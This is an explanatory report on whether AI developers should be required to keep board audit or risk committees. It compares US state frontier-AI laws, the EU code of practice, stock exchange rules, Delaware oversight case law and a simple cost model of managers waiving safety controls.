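# Required audit and risk committees at AI developers: what they add to voluntary internal controls

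## What audit and risk committees are, and how they differ from a safety team

An audit committee is a group of company directors who oversee the company's financial reporting, its auditors and its internal controls, which are checks built into the company's own work, such as a second signature on large payments. A risk committee is a group of directors who oversee how much risk the company takes and how its managers control that risk. US stock exchanges require almost every company they list to have an audit committee, and US bank regulators require large banks to have a risk committee. Developers of advanced AI have mostly relied instead on safety teams, which are made up of employees who test models, build safeguards and report to management.

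### The board and what it delegates

Shareholders usually elect a company's board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and can dismiss them. Under the corporate governance principles that the OECD revised with the G20 in 2023, the board should also guide strategy, oversee large investments, decide how much risk the company will accept and make sure its reporting systems are reliable. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large American companies, places a corporation's business under the direction of its board, but in practice managers do nearly all of the work and the board supervises them.

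Outside directors find it hard to supervise a company because they work part-time and learn most of what they know about it from its executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats this as a principal-agent problem: the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but it depends for information on the executives who take the risks, and they may report what they think it wants to hear. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or employees. Few people would agree to serve without such a rule, but it also means that a director with no cause for suspicion may be legally protected without ever checking a management report.

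Boards cope with their workload partly by forming committees, which are groups of directors to which the full board gives a defined task and powers. The Delaware Code lets a board give a committee almost all of its own powers, though the committee may not change the bylaws or approve matters on which shareholders must vote. A board can also give a committee very narrow powers. The OECD regards committees as monitors and advisers, with the whole board still responsible for the decision unless the law provides otherwise. An outsider can therefore learn little about a committee's powers from its name. One safety committee may be able to halt a product while another can only ask questions about it, depending on its charter, the document that sets out a committee's task and powers.

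The law sets much of an audit committee's charter. eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* sets out the requirements that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, makes exchanges apply to the companies they list. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside accounting firm, and it settles disagreements between that firm and management over financial reporting. It must set up a channel through which employees can raise accounting concerns anonymously. It may hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide the money the committee considers appropriate. These powers let the committee investigate without management's permission, but they don't let it stop a product, and the complaints channel covers accounting, not safety.

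The NYSE (New York Stock Exchange) also requires the committee to have at least three members. All must be able to read financial statements or learn to do so soon, and one must have accounting or financial management expertise. The committee must also discuss the company's policies on risk, but this duty is limited. According to the commentary in NYSE's 2013 filing, *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*, the chief executive and senior managers are responsible for assessing and managing risk, and the committee should discuss the guidelines they follow.

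A risk committee deals with risk in more depth. The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) applies to banking groups with assets of $50 billion to $100 billion, and larger groups face additional rules. The committee approves the group's risk policies and oversees the system that puts them into effect, and it must have no other job. It keeps full records, and at least once a quarter it meets and receives a report from the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management. That officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so bad news can reach the committee without going through the chief executive. At least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm.

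The OECD sees value in keeping the two committees separate, since an audit committee that also handles every other risk may be overloaded. But neither committee was designed for the dangers of an AI model. A bank's risk committee worries mainly about losses to the bank, whereas a model could do great harm to outsiders with little loss to its developer. An AI developer that set up such a committee would have to write a different charter and look for different expertise.

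Both kinds of committee rely on independent directors. An independent director is not an employee and has no tie to the company that could bias their judgment, though the exact definition depends on the rule. Under the NYSE tests, a director is not independent if they worked for the company within the past three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, excluding directors' fees and certain deferred pay. The eCFR rule is stricter for audit committee members, who may not accept any consulting or advisory fees from the company. The bank rule applies its detailed test only to the committee's chair. Because the NYSE's concern is independence from management, even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director. A director whose own wealth would rise with a successful launch can therefore count as independent when the committee discusses whether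 to delay it.

### The three lines model

Companies most commonly use the three lines model to divide up the work of managing risk below the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the current version as a revision of an older scheme, the "three lines of defense" (IIA, 2020).

The first line consists of the people who make and sell the product. At an AI developer, these are the research and product teams. They own the product's risks, which means they remain responsible for managing them even when others oversee their work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes naming one individual as the owner of each risk, with board-level oversight and an independent audit function as separate roles.

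The second line consists of specialists, such as compliance officers, security staff and a chief risk officer, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Most of a safety team's work belongs here. But a team that builds a filter against dangerous requests is doing first-line work, and if it then tests the filter, it is checking its own work. The model allows a team to combine first- and second-line work in this way. It also allows second-line staff to report directly to the board, which some financial regulators require. Even then, the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions.

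The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the company that checks whether controls work and reports to the board, not only to management. According to the IIA, the board should hire and fire the head of internal audit, approve the unit's plan and budget, and meet its head without managers present. Internal auditors should have free access to people and data. They make no management decisions and do not vouch for activities they were recently responsible for. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

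People in AI often call any test that a developer runs on its own model an "internal audit". A safety team's evaluation of a model is an internal audit only in this loose sense. From here on, the term has its strict sense, in which auditors examine how the company manages risk, including whether the safety team's evaluations can be trusted. Based on public information, Schuett found that none of the leading developers appeared to have an internal audit function or a board risk committee, although they may have had structures they did not disclose.

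In an external audit, an outside firm or body examines the company against a stated standard, as in the yearly audit of a company's accounts. AI developers also obtain security certificates and commission outside tests of their models from organisations such as METR, which measures dangerous capabilities. A model can do well on these tests even if the company is badly run. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks went beyond these technical matters to cover a company's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework, the published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

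### Five bodies and one test result

The table compares the bodies that might deal with a dangerous model. It shows the usual arrangement, though charters and contracts can change it. "Executive safety group" means a panel of senior staff who review the safety team's findings and advise the company's leaders.

| Body | Who appoints it | Whom it reports to | What it may see | What it may stop | Who can abolish it |
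|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Management | Management | Models and raw test results | Nothing, unless management delegates the power | Management |
| Executive safety group | Management | The company's leaders | The safety team's results and reports | Usually nothing; it recommends | Management |
| Board committee | The full board | The full board | What management sends, and whatever else its charter lets it demand | Whatever its charter allows, up to a launch | The full board, unless an outside rule requires the committee |
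| Internal audit | The board hires its head | The board or its audit committee | In principle, all people and records | Nothing; it reports failings | The board, unless an outside rule requires the function |
| External auditor | The audit committee for a listed company's accounts; usually management for model tests | Whoever appointed it | What the law or its contract provides | Nothing directly; it can withhold a clean opinion | Whoever appointed it can replace it, but a listed company must have its accounts audited |

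Suppose a developer plans to launch a model next Monday, and a test today suggests the model will guide an untrained user through a dangerous step in growing a pathogen. The safety team learns of this first. It can repeat the test, check whether the safeguards catch such requests, and write up its findings. Although the team will know more about the result than anyone else in the company, it cannot delay the launch.

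The report goes to the executive safety group. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. Under the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can approve or reject the group's recommendations. These leaders are also responsible for revenue and for keeping pace with competitors. They may well delay the launch, since a disaster would hurt the company too, but nobody inside management can force them to.

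In that same version, a committee of the board "provides oversight of these decisions". How much the committee can do by Monday depends on whether the leaders must tell it about the result before the launch or may report afterwards, whether it can order a delay, and whether it will see the test data or only a slide summarising them. The word "oversight" doesn't settle any of this. A committee that met only quarterly, the minimum for American banks, might first hear of the problem when the model had been in public use for two months.

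Internal auditors would check whether the company was following its own procedure. They would ask whether the safety team ran the test as planned and whether the summary that reached the leaders matched the raw result, but they would not rerun the test or vote on the launch. This check is useful because, according to Schuett, a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Gomez and colleagues include rapid reviews among the options, but a week is short for this kind of work. Internal audit would probably do more good months earlier, by finding that alarming results tend to stall before they reach the leaders.

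The outside firm that audits the accounts has no role here. An outside testing organisation might repeat the experiment within days if it already had access to the model, and would report its results to whoever commissioned the work, most likely management.

So the people who understand the result have no power to stop the launch, and the result may never reach the directors who do. A board committee helps only if it gets the information in time and has the power to act on it. These conditions are hard to meet, and a company can set up a committee that doesn't meet them.

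### Requirement and promise

Whether a body reports to management or to the board is a separate question from whether it must exist. Under the Delaware Code, a board "may" designate committees, so an ordinary board committee exists by the board's choice, and the board can dissolve it.

Quartz reported that OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after disbanding its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling the most extreme dangers of AI. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. This moved oversight higher in the company, but the committee was still voluntary because OpenAI had made the change itself and could have reversed it.

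A voluntary control, then, is a safety team, policy or review that the company created and may change or abolish by itself. A required committee is one that a law, regulator, exchange or binding agreement obliges the company to keep. The obligation can come from several places, and they do not bind equally tightly:

- **Statute or regulation.** The bank rule applies to every banking group above the size threshold, whether or not the group agrees.
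- **Exchange rule.** An exchange must refuse or end the listing of a company without a proper audit committee, after giving it a chance to put things right. A company that never lists its shares never comes under the rule.
- **Settlement.** A company accepts terms from a public authority, usually because it wants something that the authority could block. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main example in AI.
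- **Code that companies sign.** The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is open to developers that choose to join. As Gomez and colleagues read it, a signatory must assign responsibility for assessing how well it manages systemic risk, and must have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body. It may decide for itself who does the assessing.

The code falls between voluntary and required controls. Developers choose whether to sign it, but once they sign, they cannot change the commitment alone, the way they could change their own safety frameworks. The code also calls for a task to be done and the results reported to the board, but it does not require a committee.

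A legal requirement guarantees that a committee exists, and may also guarantee who sits on it and how often it meets, but it cannot so easily guarantee that the committee affects decisions. A substantive committee obtains its own information and changes decisions when its findings call for it, while a symbolic one only satisfies a rule or reassures outsiders. The two can look identical from outside, with the same charter and the same distinguished members, and either kind can be required or voluntary. The question is therefore what a legal requirement adds to the controls that AI developers already choose to have, and under what conditions a required committee would change a decision.

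## What laws, codes and stock exchange rules require of AI developers

No American or European statute yet requires an AI developer to have a board committee for AI risk. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the largest developers, but each lets the developer decide who inside the company oversees safety. The European Union's code of practice accepts a board committee as one of several arrangements. US stock exchanges require a board committee, but that committee oversees the company's accounts. Still, some of these rules make a company liable for breaking its own written promises, so a committee set up voluntarily can acquire some legal force.

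### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", covering ten topics. These include testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased models from theft. The ninth is "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the rest.

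The section is no more specific about who oversees whom, and it never mentions directors. A developer could comply by describing either a board committee that can halt launches or a monthly meeting of product managers. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the reviewer can be anyone, including the executive who wants the launch.

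SB 53 adds a duty to follow the framework once it exists. If a developer's framework says that a board committee will review any test showing serious biological risk before a launch, and the chief executive launches a model without that review, the company has broken state law as well as its own policy. The attorney general can then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits the company from misleading the public about its compliance.

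The developer can, however, change the framework at any time without anyone's consent. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that found its committee inconvenient could therefore remove it from the framework and publish its reasons, though publicity might deter some companies from doing so. Under the law, developers also have a reason to promise little in the first place, since a vague description of governance is harder to breach than a precise one.

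Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. The section does not require the developer to send the summary to its directors. The office could therefore learn of a danger that the board has not heard about, unless the company has arranged otherwise.

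New York's RAISE Act originally had a slightly stronger rule on internal responsibility. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law required developers to name senior compliance personnel in their safety protocols. The amendment replaced those protocols with a framework modeled on California's. The original rule would have given regulators a specific person to ask what the company had known and when, but it was no substitute for a board committee, because a compliance officer would probably have reported to management.

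New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. It also penalizes companies that fail to follow their own frameworks, by up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

New York's law differs more in who administers it. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will do so and can adopt rules to implement the law. The office may consider extra reporting and publication requirements, and could perhaps ask developers to disclose more about how their boards oversee safety. It probably could not order them to create a committee, because the Act places no duty on boards that such a rule could implement. Large developers must also file a statement with the office, naming three contacts and, if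 the company is privately held, every owner of 5% or more. The statement need not name a director responsible for safety.

### Illinois adds an outside auditor

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, contains the same list of framework topics, but it is the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030, but that requirement was removed, along with other changes, to answer the bill's opponents.

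The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework section, explains any material departures, and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

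The developer sets much of the standard that the auditor applies. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass when one with a strict framework fails over a missed step. The audit would show whether a company had skipped a board review it promised, but would not require companies to promise one.

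The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company designates and empowers the senior people who carry out its duties. This assessment could affect governance more than other parts of the report. The Act never separately orders a developer to appoint such people, but if nobody senior is in charge, the auditor will have to record that, and the company will have to publish the finding unless a permitted ground for redaction applies. This is probably as close as any of the three states comes to requiring a risk officer.

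The Illinois Act gives management more control over the auditor than the rules for financial audits do. At a listed company, the audit committee hires the accounting firm and sets its pay. Under the Illinois Act, "the developer" retains the auditor, so management can choose it. The fee cannot depend on this year's findings, but management can still pick a more agreeable firm next year. Federal law also forbids accounting firms to sell several kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, while the Illinois Act bars only financial interests. The Act also does not require the auditor to present the report to the board, or the board to respond.

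The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are easy to defend when the material describes how to bypass a model's safeguards, but they will make it harder for an auditor to check a disputed finding later.

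Even a good annual audit would come too late for the launch planned for next Monday, and the auditor has no power over releases. The auditor might report in the autumn that executives ignored a warning in the spring, which could make them more careful the following year.

The Act does give directors one kind of safety information. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel through which employees who work on serious safety incidents can report dangers or violations. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. California's SB 53 requires a nearly identical channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists the channel among the ways Illinois goes beyond California. In both states, the board may learn of an employee's report up to three months late, and it is not automatically told about a worrying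 test result that nobody reported.

The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which preceded final passage, capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failing to commission the audit was a violation, and only the attorney general could sue. These penalties are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a delayed launch could easily cost more.

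### Commitment 8 of the European code

The EU's AI Act places special legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Providers can choose to follow the code of practice to show that they comply with those duties. The code's safety chapter is addressed to few companies. In a statement that accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers.

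Under Commitment 8, a company that signs the chapter must divide up responsibility for systemic risk. The code distinguishes four tasks, which roughly follow the three lines model with the board placed above it:

| Task | What it involves | Who may take it on, in the arrangement the code offers |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
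| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the owners' work, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the company's processes are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent |

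A company that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have divided responsibility properly. But the duty itself is only to define the four tasks clearly and allocate them in a way that suits the company, so a developer could use a different structure and argue that it works as well.

Even inside the safe harbour, the board committee is optional, because the code allows the company to give oversight to "one or multiple suitable independent bodies (such as councils or boards)" instead. Its glossary defines independence for outside evaluators but not for these councils, so it is unclear whether a panel of respected scientists chosen by the chief executive and paid by the company would qualify. The listing rules are clearer because they set specific tests of independence.

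The code refers to a "management body" rather than a board in the usual American sense. This body has an executive function and a supervisory function, and in some countries separate groups of people perform the two. At an American company, the directors would ordinarily perform the supervisory function. A company can't satisfy the first option in the oversight row by forming a committee of vice-presidents.

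The code requires that the supervisors receive assurance that the company's processes are adequate. It does not specifically require them to see test results for a particular model, or to hear about an incident by a fixed deadline. By contrast, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these companies, receives a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The AI Office also receives reports of serious incidents, within two days for the most disruptive attacks on infrastructure and within fifteen for some other harms. A director who wanted the same information might have to ask for it.

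Under the code, the management body must also oversee whether those responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a safety team cannot get enough computing power to finish its tests before a launch, this clause gives directors a reason to ask about the shortage, although it doesn't require the team to report it.

Measure 4.2 comes closest to a power to stop a release. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting access to it or recalling it. The company sets the criteria, within the code's requirements, and decides who applies them. In the pathogen example, the executives responsible for the product could judge that the filters are good enough and launch on Monday. The committee would oversee how they reached that judgment,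 but the code does not give it a vote on the release.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes Commitment 8. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list, but they must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that they do.

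The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, under the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They include demanding information, gaining access to a model and ordering a recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far above the maximum in any of the three state laws. But the Commission could not fine a signatory simply for lacking a board committee. It would have to show that the company's handling of risk fell short of its legal duties under the Act, and a missing committee would be one piece of evidence.

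### Listed companies and their audit committees

The federal standards for listed companies' audit committees come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 of the act required the SEC to make stock exchanges enforce these standards. The SEC did so in Rule 10A-3, which gives audit committees their powers over accountants, complaints and advisers.

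Each exchange then added its own rules. Nasdaq, which lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has much the same requirements as the NYSE for the audit committee's size and financial skill, and does not require any member to know about AI. It also has a rule that people who helped prepare the company's financial statements in the past three years cannot serve on the committee.

Under Rule 10A-3, an AI developer that goes public has a year to make its audit committee fully independent. One member must be independent when the company's shares are registered, and a majority must be within 90 days. A fast-moving developer might have several major launches in that first year.

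Nasdaq and the NYSE exempt "controlled" companies from some other governance rules. A company is controlled if a person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. Because the test is based on votes, special classes of shares, such as those at Anthropic, can matter more than who has invested the most money. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set executive pay and choose new directors. Meta is a controlled company because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of its votes.

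The exemption for controlled companies does not cover the audit committee, which must still consist of independent directors. But the controlling shareholder elects those directors and can vote them out, so the committee may hesitate to oppose that shareholder even though it can hire its own investigators.

The larger difficulty for AI is that Section 301 and Rule 10A-3 concern accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and do not mention product or model safety. The NYSE also requires the committee to discuss policies on risk. A committee could use this broader duty to ask about model safety, but nothing obliges it to examine a given model.

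A safety problem can reach the audit committee if it affects the accounts, but usually only after the harm has happened. If users sue over a harmful model, the company may have to record an expected loss, and the committee will want to know how management estimated it. The Dodd-Frank Act requires a separate risk committee, but that requirement applies to banks, not AI developers.

Court decisions about directors' duties are somewhat more relevant. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court held that the complaint supported an inference that the directors had made no good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring food safety. The shareholder had pointed out, among other things, that no board committee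 dealt with food safety.

The decision did not make such committees compulsory, and a board can meet the duty in other ways. Shareholders also find these cases hard to win because they must prove bad faith. But directors of a Delaware AI company who had no regular way of hearing about dangerous models would be more exposed to such a claim. The new state laws may add to that exposure, because courts apply the duty most readily to a company's legal obligations, which now include following its published safety framework.

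### China's ethics committees

China requires a body with a more direct say over research, although it is not part of the board. Trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and other agencies issued in 2023, apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. An organisation working in AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, with expertise in fields such as technology, ethics and law, and must include people from outside the organisation.

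Researchers apply to the committee before they begin a project, and the committee can approve it, ask for changes or refuse. Certain high-risk projects also need review by outside experts. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. In August 2025 the industry ministry began adapting the scheme to AI.

On paper, this committee has a power that the American and European texts give no internal body. But it reviews research projects, and a model's dangerous abilities may appear only after the project has been approved and training has ended. The organisation also chooses the members, most of whom can be its own employees. The committee is more like a university's research ethics board than a group of directors who can dismiss the chief executive.

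### A bill that could reach further

In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill on May 15, 2026 that would set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The printed bill (New York State Senate, 2026) would require the office that administers the RAISE Act to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028, aimed at preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". It does not mention a board committee or a risk officer.

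The bill might still lead to a requirement for a board committee. The office would have to consider industry practice, international standards and the laws of other jurisdictions, and it could use Commitment 8 as a model. Regulators could decide that an adequate framework must name a board committee and specify what information it receives, but they could equally require only technical tests. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it before then.

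A binding agreement can be more specific than any of these rules, as OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general show, but it covers only the company that signed it. The table lists what the general rules require.

| Rule | Body required | Independence | Power to stop a release | Disclosure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None; the company describes its own governance | No rule | No internal body receives one | Public framework and model reports; regular risk summaries to the state | $1 million per violation |
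| New York, RAISE Act | None; the company describes its own governance | No rule | No internal body receives one | Much as in California, plus an ownership statement to the state | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No board body; an outside auditor every year from 2028 | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other | None; the auditor reports afterwards | Much as in New York, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
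| EU code, Commitment 8 | A board committee or other independent body, as one way to comply | Undefined for the overseeing body; the monitoring executive may not run research or products | The company must hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but chooses who decides | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; public summaries where needed | None for the code itself; under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
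| US listing rules | An audit committee | All members independent, after a phase-in for new listings | None | Financial statements and governance disclosures to investors | Loss of the listing, after a chance to put things right |
| China, 2023 ethics measures | An ethics committee, for sensitive research | Some members from outside | It can refuse a research project | Committee registration and yearly reports to the state | Depends on other laws |

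## Arguments for and against making committees compulsory

The case for requiring AI developers to keep a board committee rests on four claims: managers gain from releasing a model early; people outside the company would bear much of the harm if the model proved dangerous; managers can waive safety controls that are under their own authority; and a committee that managers cannot abolish would make those controls harder to waive. The evidence for the first three claims is fairly good. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, and critics of earlier corporate reforms have disputed versions of it for decades.

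### What the case for a requirement assumes

The claim about managers' interest in speed comes partly from expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts score a question, read each other's comments and score it again. One of its 272 participants expected competition to push firms to release models even when they know that serious harm is probable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, others have a reason to follow. But it also reports that several laboratories have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests, so managers don't always choose speed. The case for a requirement assumes only that they sometimes do, when delay is expensive enough.

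The Blue Bell ice cream case shows how harm can fall on outsiders. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) called the shareholders' losses less consequential than the three deaths, but the lawsuit was about the shareholders' losses, and any damages would go to the company. Victims can bring their own suits, which can make the company pay for some of the harm. But a pathogen made with a model's help could do far more damage than the model's developer could pay for.

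Blue Bell is also an example of a manager waiving a control. The company's vice president of operations testified in February 2026 that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the then chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 AI developers, found that in most cases the chief executive similarly keeps substantial discretion over whether to launch.

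Developers also change the controls themselves. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 existing commitments that changed meaningfully, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments added in the same revisions, and a company may have good reason to drop a test that no longer measures anything useful. Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a published framework constrains management.

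A board committee might not hold developers to their commitments any better than voluntary controls do. Anthropic's board already approves changes to its safety framework, yet by Zhu's count the revision to version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments. The directors may have agreed that the changes were sensible, but board approval did not preserve the commitments.

### When management waives a control

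Suppose the developer with the worrying pathogen test must decide whether to launch on Monday or wait for better filters. Waiting would cost it $100 million in lost sales and ground lost to rivals. Call this C. Management puts the chance of a disaster at 4%, and a disaster would cost the company $1 billion, so its own expected loss from launching, L, is $40 million. Waiving the control also has a cost, W, which might be a fine, bad publicity or a fight with the board. Management waives the control when

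C > L + W

If waiting costs the company $100 million (C) and its own expected loss from a disaster is $40 million (L), management keeps the control only if W is at least $60 million. The formula leaves out losses to everyone else. If a disaster would cost outsiders $25 billion, a 4% chance of one gives them an expected loss of $1 billion, ten times the cost of waiting. Management would still launch if W were $59 million.

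The table shows why lawmakers should not just make W as large as possible. It keeps C at 100 and L at 40 (all figures in millions of dollars).

| Expected loss to others | W | What management does | Cheapest choice for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | Launches | Wait |
| 1,000 | 60 | Waits | Wait |
| 10 | 60 | Waits | Launch |

In the last row, waiting costs 100 and launching would cost only 50, yet management waits because waiving the control is so expensive. (This treats the whole cost of waiting as a real loss, though some of it would be sales that a rival picks up.) A fixed fine for breaking the rules would be the same for this launch as for the dangerous one in the row above. A committee that examined the evidence could object to the dangerous launch and agree to this one. This is perhaps the best reason to want a committee and not just a bigger fine, but it depends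 on the directors being able to tell the two cases apart.

A committee can also correct management's estimate of L. Managers who want to launch may persuade themselves that the chance of disaster is 4% when the raw results suggest 12%. At 12%, L is 120, and waiting is in the company's own interest even if W is zero. In this case, the directors would only have to obtain the raw results and insist that management re-examine them.

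### What raises the cost of waiving

Fines under the American state laws do little to raise W in this example, since a $1 million fine that is sure to be imposed makes W equal to 1. The EU's AI Act could raise it much more. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover is $300 million, and a 20% chance of paying it brings W to 60.

Notice duties include California's rule on changed frameworks and the European code's requirement for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. They work through publicity, so they raise W only if readers can find out what changed. Zhu found that for 64% of material changes, readers could not identify the change and its direction from the developer's own account. For 30% of changes, the account did not mention even the general topic. Changes that weakened a framework were harder to spot than changes that strengthened one. Google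 DeepMind, for instance, dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that accelerates research, but its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

If exposure would cost the company $60 million but readers have only a 36% chance of noticing, W, the expected cost of exposure, is about $22 million, and management waives the control. California's law does not seem to have made changes much easier to notice so far. The share of hard-to-identify changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which would bring W closer to $60 million. The list would still miss a one-off waiver, which doesn't change the framework's text. Outsiders would learn of the waiver only from an auditor, an employee or the company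 itself.

Independent directors raise W in a more personal way, because the chief executive has to explain the waiver to people who do not work for the company, the minutes record the explanation, and a director who objects may resign in public. If the committee has a veto, the directors make the comparison instead of management, though directors with large shareholdings would face much the same C and L as the managers.

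Formal tests of independence can also miss the ties that matter. W.J. Rankin, a director of Blue Bell, had risen from administrative assistant to chief financial officer under the Kruse family, who ran the company. The family later led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. The trial court thought Rankin could judge the chief executive, Paul Kruse, impartially, because the two had voted differently on whether to split the roles of chairman and chief executive. The Supreme Court disagreed because, as Strine explained, deciding to sue someone is a much bigger step than voting against them on a governance question. Rankin retired as an executive in 2014, so if Blue Bell had been listed on the NYSE, the three-year bar on treating former employees as independent would have stopped applying to him in 2017, although the board would still have had to decide that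 no other material tie remained.

### What Delaware directors must do

Directors may also worry about being sued. Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, and lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case.

Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees. Federal law barred it from paying doctors for referring certain patients, and prosecutors alleged that it had done so through consulting agreements and research grants. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued to make the directors cover the loss, and the two sides agreed to settle. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, had to decide whether the terms were fair, which meant judging how strong the claim was.

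A 1963 Delaware decision held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not install "a corporate system of espionage". Allen read it narrowly, concluding that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that brings them timely and accurate information. But they are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reasonable system. Allen thought this demanding test for liability was probably good for shareholders, because it would make qualified people more willing to serve as directors.

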